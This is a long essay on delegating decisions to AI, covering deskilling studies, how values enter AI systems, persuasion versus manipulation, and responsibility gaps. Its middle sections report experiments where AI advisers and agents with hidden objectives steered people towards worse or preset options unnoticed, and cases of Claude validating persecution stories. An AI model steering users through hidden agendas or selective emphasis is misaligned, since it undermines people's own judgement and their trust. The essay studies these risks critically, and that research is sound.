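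People can delegate a decision and still practise making it, as a doctor does when she makes her own diagnosis before looking at the system's. People can also check some decisions without being able to make them. A diner who can't cook knows when a steak is burnt, and an investor can see that his fund did worse than the market. Checking takes more skill when mistakes stay hidden, as when a doctor misses a growth that nobody discovers for years. Someone who has lost a skill can still take a decision away from a machine by giving it to a competent person, if any remain.

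### Practical wisdom

Aristotle used the word *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, for the ability to see what a particular situation requires. He thought that young people could be good at geometry but not yet practically wise, because practical wisdom takes experience. In *AI and Phronesis* (2022), Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman argue that people develop practical wisdom and moral virtue by habitually making humdrum judgements, many of which AI is replacing. They warn that people risk losing their moral competence by automating these judgements.

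Suppose a manager writes to every job applicant she turns down. Each time, she has to judge how much of the truth will help and how much will only hurt. After two hundred letters, she may be better at giving her own staff bad news. If an AI assistant writes the letters, she misses that practice, and nobody notices because the letters are fine.

However, Aristotle also observed that playing the lyre produces bad players as well as good ones. A manager who has been curt two hundred times has mostly practised being curt. Many everyday choices also teach people little about how to live, and someone who no longer has to compare energy tariffs may spend the time on harder judgements, such as how to help a son who has stopped going to school. Eisikovits and Feldman's argument is most convincing for decisions about how to treat other people, especially when the person deciding sees how those people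 react. It rests on a theory of how character develops, so it can't show how much practice people can safely give up.

### Colonoscopists without their AI

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen and switches on or off automatically depending on the day. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with AI-free colonoscopies from the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. All 19 doctors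 were experienced and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other things had changed too. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. On days when the AI was on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. This was also lower than before the software arrived, though the difference could be due to chance. If it was not chance, either the doctors had become less attentive even when using the AI, or something else, such as the extra patients, lowered detection rates both with and without it.

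If the doctors did get worse without the AI, trials may also overstate its benefits. A trial in Poland comparing days with and without the AI would show detection rising from 22.4% to 25.3% with the software, even though the same doctors had found more adenomas before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that this effect made AI look better in earlier trials.

The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so their results can't show whether a loss of skill would last. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

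| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group differed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss seen in Poland may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would make sense if doctors have picked up a habit of waiting for the on-screen marker, even when the software is off, rather than lost their skill.

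The Norwegian study can't rule out a lasting loss, though. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The inexperienced doctors would probably have improved anyway in the roughly 17 months between their first and last phases, which could hide a loss. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found no decline in detection without AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls that study reassuring. AI may even help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later results from trainees who had learned with AI, but it covered only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling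 among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one.

### Reasoning with AI and after it

Experiments on reasoning can randomly assign people to use AI, but many last only minutes. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied cognitive surrender, their term for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, where a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking, such as by using a calculator while comparing mortgages.

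In three experiments, researchers gave 1,372 people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one famous example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first experiment, some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others. Participants without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time.

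In the three experiments, people sometimes consulted the chatbot when its answer was wrong, and Shaw and Nave count 73% of those cases as surrender. That figure is probably too high, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to reach on their own. Some participants may have accepted it because they had already made the same mistake. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better guide to the harm.

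The participants could still reason. In the third experiment, paying them a small amount for each correct answer and giving them immediate feedback increased how often they rejected the chatbot's wrong answers from 20% to 42%. Many people can evidently check an AI's answer but don't bother unless they have a reason to.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people solve problems after losing access to AI. In one experiment, 585 people worked through 11 fraction problems, about half of them with GPT-5 available, and then everyone did three more without it. Those who had had the AI solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for the others. An earlier version found a bigger gap, 57% against 74%, but probably overstated it because it screened out weak participants less effectively in the AI group.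 In that version, people who had had AI also skipped more problems, which Liu and colleagues interpret as giving up more easily. The difference in skipping was smaller in the second version and could have been chance.

How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second version, participants who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The groups scored similarly on an easy test beforehand, but participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference may have other causes.

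Liu and colleagues removed the AI without warning, tested people minutes later, and paid nothing extra for correct answers. The people without AI had also just practised on eleven fraction problems, while many in the AI group had not. The gap may therefore come from missed practice or a brief loss of motivation rather than the loss of an ability people had before.

Missed practice also explains the results of a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students, which *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises. Students who practised mathematics with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better than other students during practice, but 17% worse in a later exam without it. According to Liu and colleagues, a version of the AI designed to tutor students did less harm. The students had failed to learn something new, which is a serious problem for a school but is weak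 evidence of how AI would affect an accountant who has known her job for twenty years.

### What would show a lasting loss

A convincing study would start by measuring how well experienced people decide without AI. It would then randomly assign some of them to work with AI for many months and others to work without it, with similar workloads. At the end, both groups would take the same test without AI, with fair warning and a reason to try hard. They would take another test after several months without AI. If the AI group did worse on both tests, the loss would be lasting. If it did worse only on the first, the researchers should also report how long recovery took, because hospital staff who need six weeks to regain a skill couldn't rely on it during a one-day software failure.

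Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI, in random order. This works well if AI's effect is temporary. But if AI causes a lasting loss of skill, doctors who start with it will still be affected during their AI-free period, making the two periods harder to compare. Assigning some doctors to work with AI and others without it would avoid this problem, but the study would need many more doctors, and hospitals that already rely on AI may be unwilling to do without it for a year.

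### Skills people can afford to lose

Even a lasting loss might not matter much. Many people have become worse at mental arithmetic and at finding their way with a map, and few of them mind. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this kind of change "skill reallocation" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study. When a tool reliably does part of a job, doctors practise that part less and pay more attention to others, such as making sure that the camera sees the whole bowel wall. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong.

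That may be right, but the Polish study found no improvement in anything else the doctors did. Budzyń and two co-authors replied to the letter, stressing that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and cited research in which heavy automation had weakened pilots' manual flying skills.

Buijsman and colleagues think calculators are a poor guide to AI, because calculators are far more reliable and their serious failures are easier to spot. Children still learn arithmetic before they rely on calculators, because it gives them a general understanding of numbers. For the same reason, Buijsman and colleagues think people will still need to learn to code, so that they can tell whether a program works well and diagnose its faults.

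It also matters who else has the skill and how suddenly someone might need it. Few people can shoe a horse, but that does no harm because farriers still can. A driver whose phone dies can pull over and ask for directions, but a pilot whose autopilot cuts out in a storm has no time to relearn how to fly. If every hospital buys the same detection software, doctors will all get out of practice together, and a doctor who doubts the software may have no colleague who can do better. Decision skills are therefore most worth keeping where failures are hard to see, help would come too late and everyone depends on similar systems.

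### Knowing when to delegate

Judging when to delegate may be the one skill that people can't give up entirely. If a woman asks a second AI system which decisions to leave to the first, she has to judge whether to trust the second, and asking a third would only postpone the problem. She can get help from other people, such as a regulator that tests AI systems as drug regulators test medicines. But the regulator's staff then need the skill, and she still has to work out whether their approval covers what she wants the system to do.

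This skill depends partly on the skills people are tempted to give up. Buijsman and colleagues emphasise metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, which includes the doubt that makes someone stop and check. They cite research in which doctors who relied on AI became less confident in their own diagnoses, and they worry that such doctors will hesitate to reject bad advice. But less confidence would have helped the bail judges who did worse by overriding an algorithm.

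People need their confidence to rise and fall with how likely they are to be right. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants' more confident answers were somewhat more likely to be correct. But on average they were about as confident when the chatbot was set to be wrong as when it was set to be right, so they could not rely much on their doubts to notice its mistakes.

Buijsman and colleagues want AI systems to provide some of the missing warnings. A system could alert its user when a case is unlike its training data, or point out facts that suggest a different conclusion. For example, NarxCare, which estimates whether a patient may be addicted to opioids, counts painkillers the patient bought for a pet, so a note about prescriptions from a vet would help the doctor. The doctor must also be free to act on the note. Doctors who prescribe more than NarxCare advises can get a reputation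 as overprescribers and may lose their licences.

Another proposal is to give people and AI separate tasks, so that people do more than correct the AI's work. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system assessed each scan independently, and either could send a woman for more tests. This pairing detected more cancers than the usual two radiologists, and the radiologist still practised reading scans without help. However, the AI replaced the second radiologist, so radiologists as a whole would get only half as much practice.

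Buijsman and colleagues recommend that when people have to share a task with AI, they regularly do it alone. Van de Sande and colleagues propose periods of "AI-off practice", in real work or in simulation, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without AI. If the AI does help, practising without it on real patients makes their examinations less accurate, which is a reason to prefer simulation where it is realistic enough. Buijsman and colleagues know of no evidence yet on whether such training helps people notice an AI's failures. The man with the investments could try it with little effort by choosing his own funds on paper once a year before looking at what the agent chose. If he can no longer understand why the choices differ, he should relearn the basics or find an adviser while he still has time to do it calmly.

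## Whose values guide a delegated decision

The man with the investments may find that his list of funds differs from his agent's even though neither contains a mistake. He may have left out tobacco companies because his father died of lung cancer, while the agent kept them in because its developer designed it to seek the best return for a given risk. Nobody can tell from past returns which list is better. If he adopts the agent's list, he has delegated a decision about tobacco as well as one about money, and he may not know whose view of tobacco he has accepted.

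### How values get into the system

Values enter a delegated decision most obviously through the objective, the result that the system optimises for. A hospital that sets its scheduling software to minimise the average wait has decided, perhaps without noticing, that seeing ten patients with sore knees quickly can make up for seeing one heart patient late.

Language models also pick up values from their training data. They learn from text people have written, and then often from annotators who compare two answers and mark the better one. Harvard SEAS's *SEAS Researchers Expose Hidden “Alignment Discretion” Shaping AI Behavior* points out that this method records which answer an annotator preferred but not why. Suppose a user asks how to hide a debt from his wife. One annotator may care more about his privacy and another about her interest in knowing. Thousands of these judgments shape the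 model, and users cannot look them up.

Developers also write rules for their models. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) notes that training now often includes examples that developers generate from these rules. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, says the model should respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives, offer balanced views and be wary of promoting its own opinions. Claude may change people's beliefs only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument. The constitution adds that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid models from steering users to pursue the models' own agenda, and count selective emphasis as steering. Both documents rank the user's wishes below the developer's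 rules and, in many matters, below the wishes of the business that runs the product. They state only what each company wants from its models, which may behave differently.

When the rules don't settle a decision, the outcome depends on the model's default leanings. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno describe one danger, implicit value transmission, in which users take on values that came from the model's training and from company decisions. Users who mistake the model's advice for neutral information don't know this is happening.

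The user's instructions can correct some of this. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), an agent running on the model GLM-5.2 analysed whether an exposure, such as alcohol, affects the incidence of a disease. Its rate of reaching a given conclusion differed by 88 percentage points between a framing that fitted its prior beliefs and one that went against them. The gap fell to 72 points when the prompt specified that the goal was the total causal effect, and to 54 when the prompt also identified which measurements came after the exposure.

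Instructions can also add the user's own bias. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave agents different prior beliefs without asking for any particular result. The agents tried different analyses and tended to choose final analyses that matched those beliefs. An agent may therefore present an opinion the user mentioned in passing as a finding.

Because many parties contribute values, calling a system "aligned" means little unless we say with whom. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) proposes asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. The investment agent may be aligned enough for the man's sister, who cares only about her pension. It could also be worth using for the man himself, if it picks funds much better than he does and he can tell it to leave out tobacco.

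### Persuasion, nudging and manipulation

Suppose a bank's assistant helps a woman choose a pension fund, and the bank wants her to choose its own. The assistant persuades her if it offers reasons she can examine and reject, for example that the fund charges half as much as its rivals. It nudges her if it makes the fund easier to choose, such as by listing it first or selecting it in advance, without removing the other funds or raising their price. It manipulates her if it bypasses her judgement, for instance by playing on her fear of poverty or hiding what the bank earns from the fund.

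Manipulation breaches the authenticity condition because it gives her a motive through the kind of influence that Dworkin's procedural independence rules out. Persuasion doesn't breach it, and a nudge may or may not. She probably wouldn't mind learning that the box came ticked because the fund is cheap and suits most people her age. But if she learned that it came ticked because the bank makes more money that way, she might well disown the choice, and on Christman's account that would count against the choice being her own.

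Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI advisers clearly manipulated people. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues had 233 people consult an AI adviser about ordinary matters, such as buying a fitness tracker or coping with a fight with a close friend. One adviser was neutral. Two others had a hidden objective to promote a worse option, and one of these also used established influence tactics. The hidden objectives multiplied the odds that people would prefer a worse option by roughly five to eight. The shift towards worse options reached 38 percentage points on financial questions and 20 on emotional questions. Depending on the adviser and the type of scenario, 76% to 87% of participants still called the advisers with hidden objectives helpful. People who feel well advised may therefore have been manipulated,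 so asking them is a poor way to detect manipulation.

Influence can also build up over months without any single message being objectionable. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI that remembers personal details and speaks to users in a caring voice. It uses the term "autonomy situations" for cases where decisions shift to the system, or where the system shapes them without the user noticing. Signs include handing over important choices and asking only for confirmation. The paper recommends that systems respond to these signs in the conversation instead of treating whole groups, such as older people, as vulnerable. That would spare mentally sharp older people some condescension, but a system has to follow a relationship for some time to see where it is heading, which reduces the user's privacy.

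### Fifty analysts and a coin

Persuasion is harder to assess than manipulation, and the best evidence on it concerns experts at work. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) starts from the common assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 50 analysts trained in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates cause and effect. Each worked with Claude Code on a report for the board of a fictional farming cooperative.

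The cooperative offered its members an advisory service, and about 40% had signed up. The board had to decide whether to extend the service to everyone or discontinue it. The board wanted productivity to rise by about 3% to 4%, but had not defined productivity. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the decisions this left to the analysts, each with two defensible options.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
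|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Changes over time, between farms with and without the service | Levels, adjusted for other differences between farms |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | The full membership |
| Weighting | Every farm equally | Farms by how much they produce |
| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

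For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent received hidden instructions naming that option. They also required it to stay honest, not distort the data, and change its position if the data clearly supported the other option.

On the four analytical decisions, participants sided with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. An option was about 72 percentage points more popular when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. When the agent disagreed with participants who had already taken a side, they switched 60% of the time. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, adds that none of research experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI reliably weakened the effect.

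The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller direct effect, of 17 points (*p* = 0.069, just above the usual threshold of 0.05). But the four earlier decisions had already shaped much of the outcome. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), each could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, enough to push it over or under the board's threshold. The results of the four coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so another trial should repeat it before anyone relies on the exact figure.

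Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. People usually explain a choice by giving their reasons without saying where they heard them, so the 15% is less worrying than the fact that nobody suspected the agent of having a preset position. Participants who always followed the agent were also as confident in their recommendations as everyone else.

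KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, compares the result to anchoring, where the first number or opinion offered pulls the discussion towards it. In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its position before the participant had taken one. In 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently.

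Another 11 analysts chose to work without AI. IT之家 reports that 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent, and that their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65. The group was tiny, with only six flawed analyses, and because its members chose to work unaided, they may have been weaker or less careful to begin with. Still, an employer that banned the agent to protect its analysts' judgement might end up with independent analyses that are wrong.

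The trial used one task and synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of analysis experience. Someone who had advised farmers for ten years would probably have had firmer views on how to measure a yield. The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. The agent was also instructed to favor some options over others, unlike ordinary agents. But when the researchers ran an agent without this instruction, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Ordinary agents evidently favor some options too, though they may not promote them as strongly.

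### Does honest persuasion reduce autonomy?

The agent made honest arguments in plain view, and the analysts could have rejected them. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind quoted by 新智元, therefore goes too far in calling the result classic subconscious manipulation. Even Wolff, the strictest of the philosophers on this subject, accepts that an autonomous person can learn from a colleague by following the proof. An analyst who weighed the case for measuring yield per hectare and found it good made her own judgement, even if the idea wasn't hers.

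The problems with this defence are that the analysts heard only one side and didn't know it. A barrister may argue for one party because everyone in court knows which party is paying and somebody else argues for the other. An agent that seems to be a neutral assistant has no opponent. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, its selective emphasis would be steering if the agenda were the model's own, and the effect on the analyst is the same when the agenda comes from hidden instructions.

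The trial also can't distinguish people who were convinced from people who went along with the agent, as Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge. Participants who repeated the agent's arguments may have found them persuasive, or they may have deferred to the agent and borrowed its arguments later to explain a choice they had barely considered. Deferring to a system that makes far fewer coding errors can be sensible, but people can't decide whether to defer if they don't realise they are doing it.

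One might reply that something arbitrary always settles a choice between two defensible options. Without the agent's input, an analyst might have done whatever her first boss used to do. Choosing by coin flip is no worse than that, and few people would object to it on a purely technical question.

But some of these choices depended partly on values. Weighting farms equally counts a smallholder as much as an estate, while weighting by production favours the estate. Measuring yield per hectare treats land as the scarce resource, while measuring yield per unit of cost treats money as the scarce resource. These choices depend on what the cooperative is for, so they belonged to its board and members. An analyst who made them alone would also have substituted her own values for theirs. It was probably best to ask the board which weighting to use.

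An agent could make that more likely by flagging each such choice when it comes up. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that it either give the best argument for every option or ask for the user's view before offering its own. Turner thinks analysts can get much of this today with a file of standing instructions that requires the agent to state its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently.

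### Asking Claude what to say

Outside work, people consult AI about decisions where their own values matter most, such as whether to leave a partner. Sharma and colleagues used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her values, or her actions don't fit her values.

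One study gives the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might lead her to believe that the forest is scrubland. It might leave her facts intact but pressure her into ranking economic needs above the forest. Or she might value the forest but, short of time, have the assistant draft a public comment that doesn't express her position. The study looked for conversations that could have each kind of effect.

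| Category | What could happen | A pattern in the conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | The user forms false beliefs | Claude validated elaborate stories of persecution |
| Value judgement distortion potential | The user hands moral judgements to the AI | Claude pronounced people "toxic" or "narcissistic" and prescribed what to do about the relationship |
| Action distortion potential | The user outsources value-laden decisions or actions | Claude wrote romantic messages word for word, with emojis and advice on when to send them |

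Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and disempowerment potential was more common when users were vulnerable. It was also more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle, health and wellness. Hundreds of millions of people use AI assistants, so even rare problems affect many of them.

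The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom reveals what the user values or does next. For example, a woman whose messages to her father always make things worse may send Claude's draft because it expresses what she means. Her transcript could look much like that of a man who has stopped thinking about what he wants to say. Some users did come back and express regret about messages Claude had drafted, in phrases such as "it wasn't me". The method can also miss harm that builds up over many conversations, since it examines them one at a time.

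Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline in all three categories. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer and is used to guide training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher. A developer that trains on quick ratings may therefore teach a model to take over decisions. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the ratings come only from users who chose to give them, and that some of those users may want to defer.

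In the same feedback data, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The researchers don't know why. Different people may have started giving feedback, or users may have come to trust the models more.

The study's standard is open to dispute. Sharma and colleagues hold that each person must discover her values for herself, so an AI that substitutes its own judgement risks disempowering her, even if it is meant to help. Someone who takes her values from her church could object that she never set out to discover them. The researchers partly allow for this, since they don't treat deference as disempowering in itself, but their classifier still has to infer from a transcript which values are the user's own.

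### A thousand committees

A person who adopts a model's values mainly affects herself and the people around her, but when many people adopt the same model's values, their decisions become more alike, which researchers call homogenisation. Suppose 1,000 school committees must each decide whether to award travel grants to the poorest pupils or to those who live furthest away, and both rules are defensible. If the committees choose independently and are equally likely to pick either rule, about 500 will pick each, and the count will seldom fall outside 470 to 530. If they all consult one model that leans towards the poorest pupils, and follow it 86% of the time, about 860 will pick that rule.

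The effect grows when a policy involves several choices. Four choices allow 16 combinations, so if 1,000 committees decided independently, about 63 would settle on each combination. If the committees shared an 86% lean toward the same option on each choice, about 547 would adopt the same policy (0.86⁴, assuming the choices don't affect one another).

An official who saw 860 committees agree on a rule might take that as strong evidence that the rule is good, even though most of them had consulted the same adviser. IT之家 reports that the researchers who ran the analysts' trial warn of this kind of false consensus. If the rule has a flaw, fewer committees are also doing something different that it could be compared with. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite work on "algorithmic monoculture", which found that a shared algorithm can leave society worse off even if it makes each user's decisions more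 accurate.

Uniformity is sometimes an improvement, as it would be among asylum judges. It does more harm where people have good reasons to decide differently, for example because a rural school has different needs from a city one.

Some evidence suggests that agents vary more than the example assumes. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each test 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Seventy-three teams of researchers had already studied this question using the same data. The human teams sampled in the paper had tried about 16 statistical models each, while Codex tried 18 per run and Claude Code 53. Codex's methods were as diverse as the human teams', Claude Code's were more diverse, and no agent's model was identical to a human team's. Both agents' estimates were mostly close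 to the humans'.

This is hard to reconcile with the agent that picked the same five options in 91% of runs, but the tasks were different. An agent that may run 53 models can try both options when it faces a choice, while the cooperative's analysts had to choose one. The agents in the immigration study also shared habits. Codex used the same standard regression method in 95% of runs, and both agents seem to have built their overall measure of support for social policy from a more uniform set of questions than people did.

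The agents were more easily swayed when they drew conclusions. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, it declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%, although the estimates hardly changed. It mostly did this by leaving out the rule for deciding what counts as support. Giving the agents only an anti-immigration outlook changed their methods but not their verdicts, whereas in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* a belief alone skewed the results. The tasks differed, which may explain the contrast, and for now it is not safe to assume that an agent will ignore its user's opinions.

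Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno don't think homogenisation is inevitable. People write different prompts, models from different cultures may give different advice, personalised systems may tailor answers to the user, and some people distrust algorithms and ignore them. If the 1,000 committees used ten models with different leanings, their choices would spread out again.

Varied choices don't show that the committees made them, though. In the analysts' trial, the coin sent about half the agents each way, so the group stayed diverse even while the agents settled most of the decisions. Ten models with different leanings could likewise settle most of the committees' decisions and still produce varied choices. Personalisation is more promising, because a model that has been told a committee's values can apply those instead of its own. But a committee that has never discussed its priorities has given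 the model nothing to apply. KIberblick advises people to note which way they lean before they write a prompt. A committee could do this in five minutes if each member wrote down a preferred rule and one reason for it.

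## Who is responsible for a delegated decision

Suppose a committee lets an AI model choose the rule for awarding travel grants, and the rule gives them to the poorest pupils. A girl who lives forty miles away leaves school because her family can't afford the train but earns slightly too much to qualify. The committee may still have to explain the rule to her mother. If her mother asks who is responsible, the answer depends on which kind of responsibility she means.

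Causal responsibility belongs to anyone or anything that contributed to the result. The committee, the model, its developer and the railway company all did, so establishing it doesn't help the mother. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame or credit, and who owes her an explanation. Legal responsibility concerns who must pay, accept a penalty or put things right. The law can assign it to someone who did nothing wrong, as when an employer must pay for damage that a careless employee caused.

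Philosophers usually treat control and knowledge as the two conditions for blame. According to *Owning Decisions*, a paper on AI decision support, it is fair to hold someone accountable for misconduct only if she knew what she was doing and had control over it. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* requires only a minimum of each. A nurse who injects the wrong drug from a mislabelled bottle lacks knowledge, and a driver whose new brakes fail lacks control. The committee meets both conditions, because it knew where its pupils lived and could have chosen the other rule. It is harder to find anyone who meets both when a system does something nobody expected.

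### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He begins with ordinary objects such as candles. If a man burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. Everyone knows what a candle is supposed to do, and this knowledge gives the user control over it.

A machine that learns may stop behaving as anyone intended. Matthias imagines an advanced version of Sony's robot dog that discovers, by trial and error, that galloping saves its battery. It gallops through a flat and injures a child. The manufacturer never programmed it to gallop, and all the parents did was switch it on. The argument runs:

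1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and knew enough to foresee it.
2. A machine that learns in use can do things that neither its manufacturer nor its user could predict or control.
3. The machine itself cannot deserve blame.
4. So when such a machine harms someone, it may be that nobody deserves blame.
5. But someone ought to answer for the harm.

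Matthias concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or live with a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, recounts how Robert Sparrow extended the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the killing, so armies should not use weapons that kill without anyone being responsible. Both versions depend on the fifth step. When a technician on Earth steers a vehicle into a hole on Mars because of a sandstorm and a twenty-minute radio delay, nobody is to blame, and nobody thinks anyone should be.

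*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* rejects the third premise and argues that some AI systems can deserve blame. Even if that is right, blaming the robot dog does little for the child's parents. The robot can't pay a hospital bill, and its manufacturer would welcome having the blame fall on the robot instead.

The second premise is easier to attack, because people can foresee a kind of accident without foreseeing the particular one. Matthias stresses that a system that learns by trial and error is bound to make errors. A manufacturer that knows this can limit the dog's speed, and deserves blame if it doesn't. Matthias also concedes in a footnote that a company might be responsible for selling a learning lift without warning customers about its dangers.

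A smaller gap remains despite this objection. Matthias describes software that looks for lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. Its developers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but as a result it sometimes reports cancer in a healthy patient. A woman might sell her land to pay for treatment and then learn that she was never ill. If the developers tested the software properly and the clinic explained its limits, she has lost her land even though everyone took reasonable care.

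### Three replies

Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that the technology creates no gap in responsibility. As Danaher summarises the argument, if we can trace the harm to a human who deserves blame, there is no gap. If we can't, and machines are not the sort of thing one can blame, then it is a mistake to demand someone to blame. On this view, the woman with the false diagnosis has had terrible luck and is looking for a culprit who doesn't exist.

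This is a good reply if blame is all she wants. But a report for the European Commission, which Danaher also describes, distinguishes having nobody to blame from having nobody to explain the harm publicly or pay for it. The report also covers cases where nobody has a duty to prevent future harm. Tigard's argument doesn't show that she is mistaken to want an explanation or the price of the land.

Maximilian Kiener (2025) proposes a way for someone to take on a duty to explain a delegated decision. He argues that taking responsibility could be a power like consent. When a patient consents to an operation, she changes what the surgeon may do. Similarly, the head of a clinic could say that she will answer for the software, and from then on she would owe patients an explanation even though she did nothing blameworthy. Kiener thinks that people can do this before or after the harm. They take on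 a duty to answer for what happened, but need not accept blame or punishment.

She could tell the woman why the clinic bought the software, how it tested it and what it will change, though perhaps not why the software classified that image as showing cancer. The proposal's weakness is that taking responsibility is voluntary, so the head of the clinic could keep quiet or pressure a trainee into volunteering. A clinic could avoid this by naming, before it starts using a system, a person who will answer for it and has the power to switch it off.

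Danaher claims that some responsibility gaps are welcome when people face tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and every option leaves something wrong. For example, a physician may be able to save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50. She can persuade herself that the choice was easy, pass it to somebody else, or make it and live with it. Passing it to a colleague moves the distress to the colleague. A machine feels no distress, so delegating the choice to it could spare everyone, provided that nobody then traces the choice back to the physician.

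The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegating doesn't reduce responsibility, so hospital managers who have a machine divide a budget between treatments are just as responsible as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that deciding to delegate can be blameless even when making the choice oneself would not be, and that it is often unfair to blame people for tragic choices. He would use a social insurance fund to compensate people who suffer unexpected harm.

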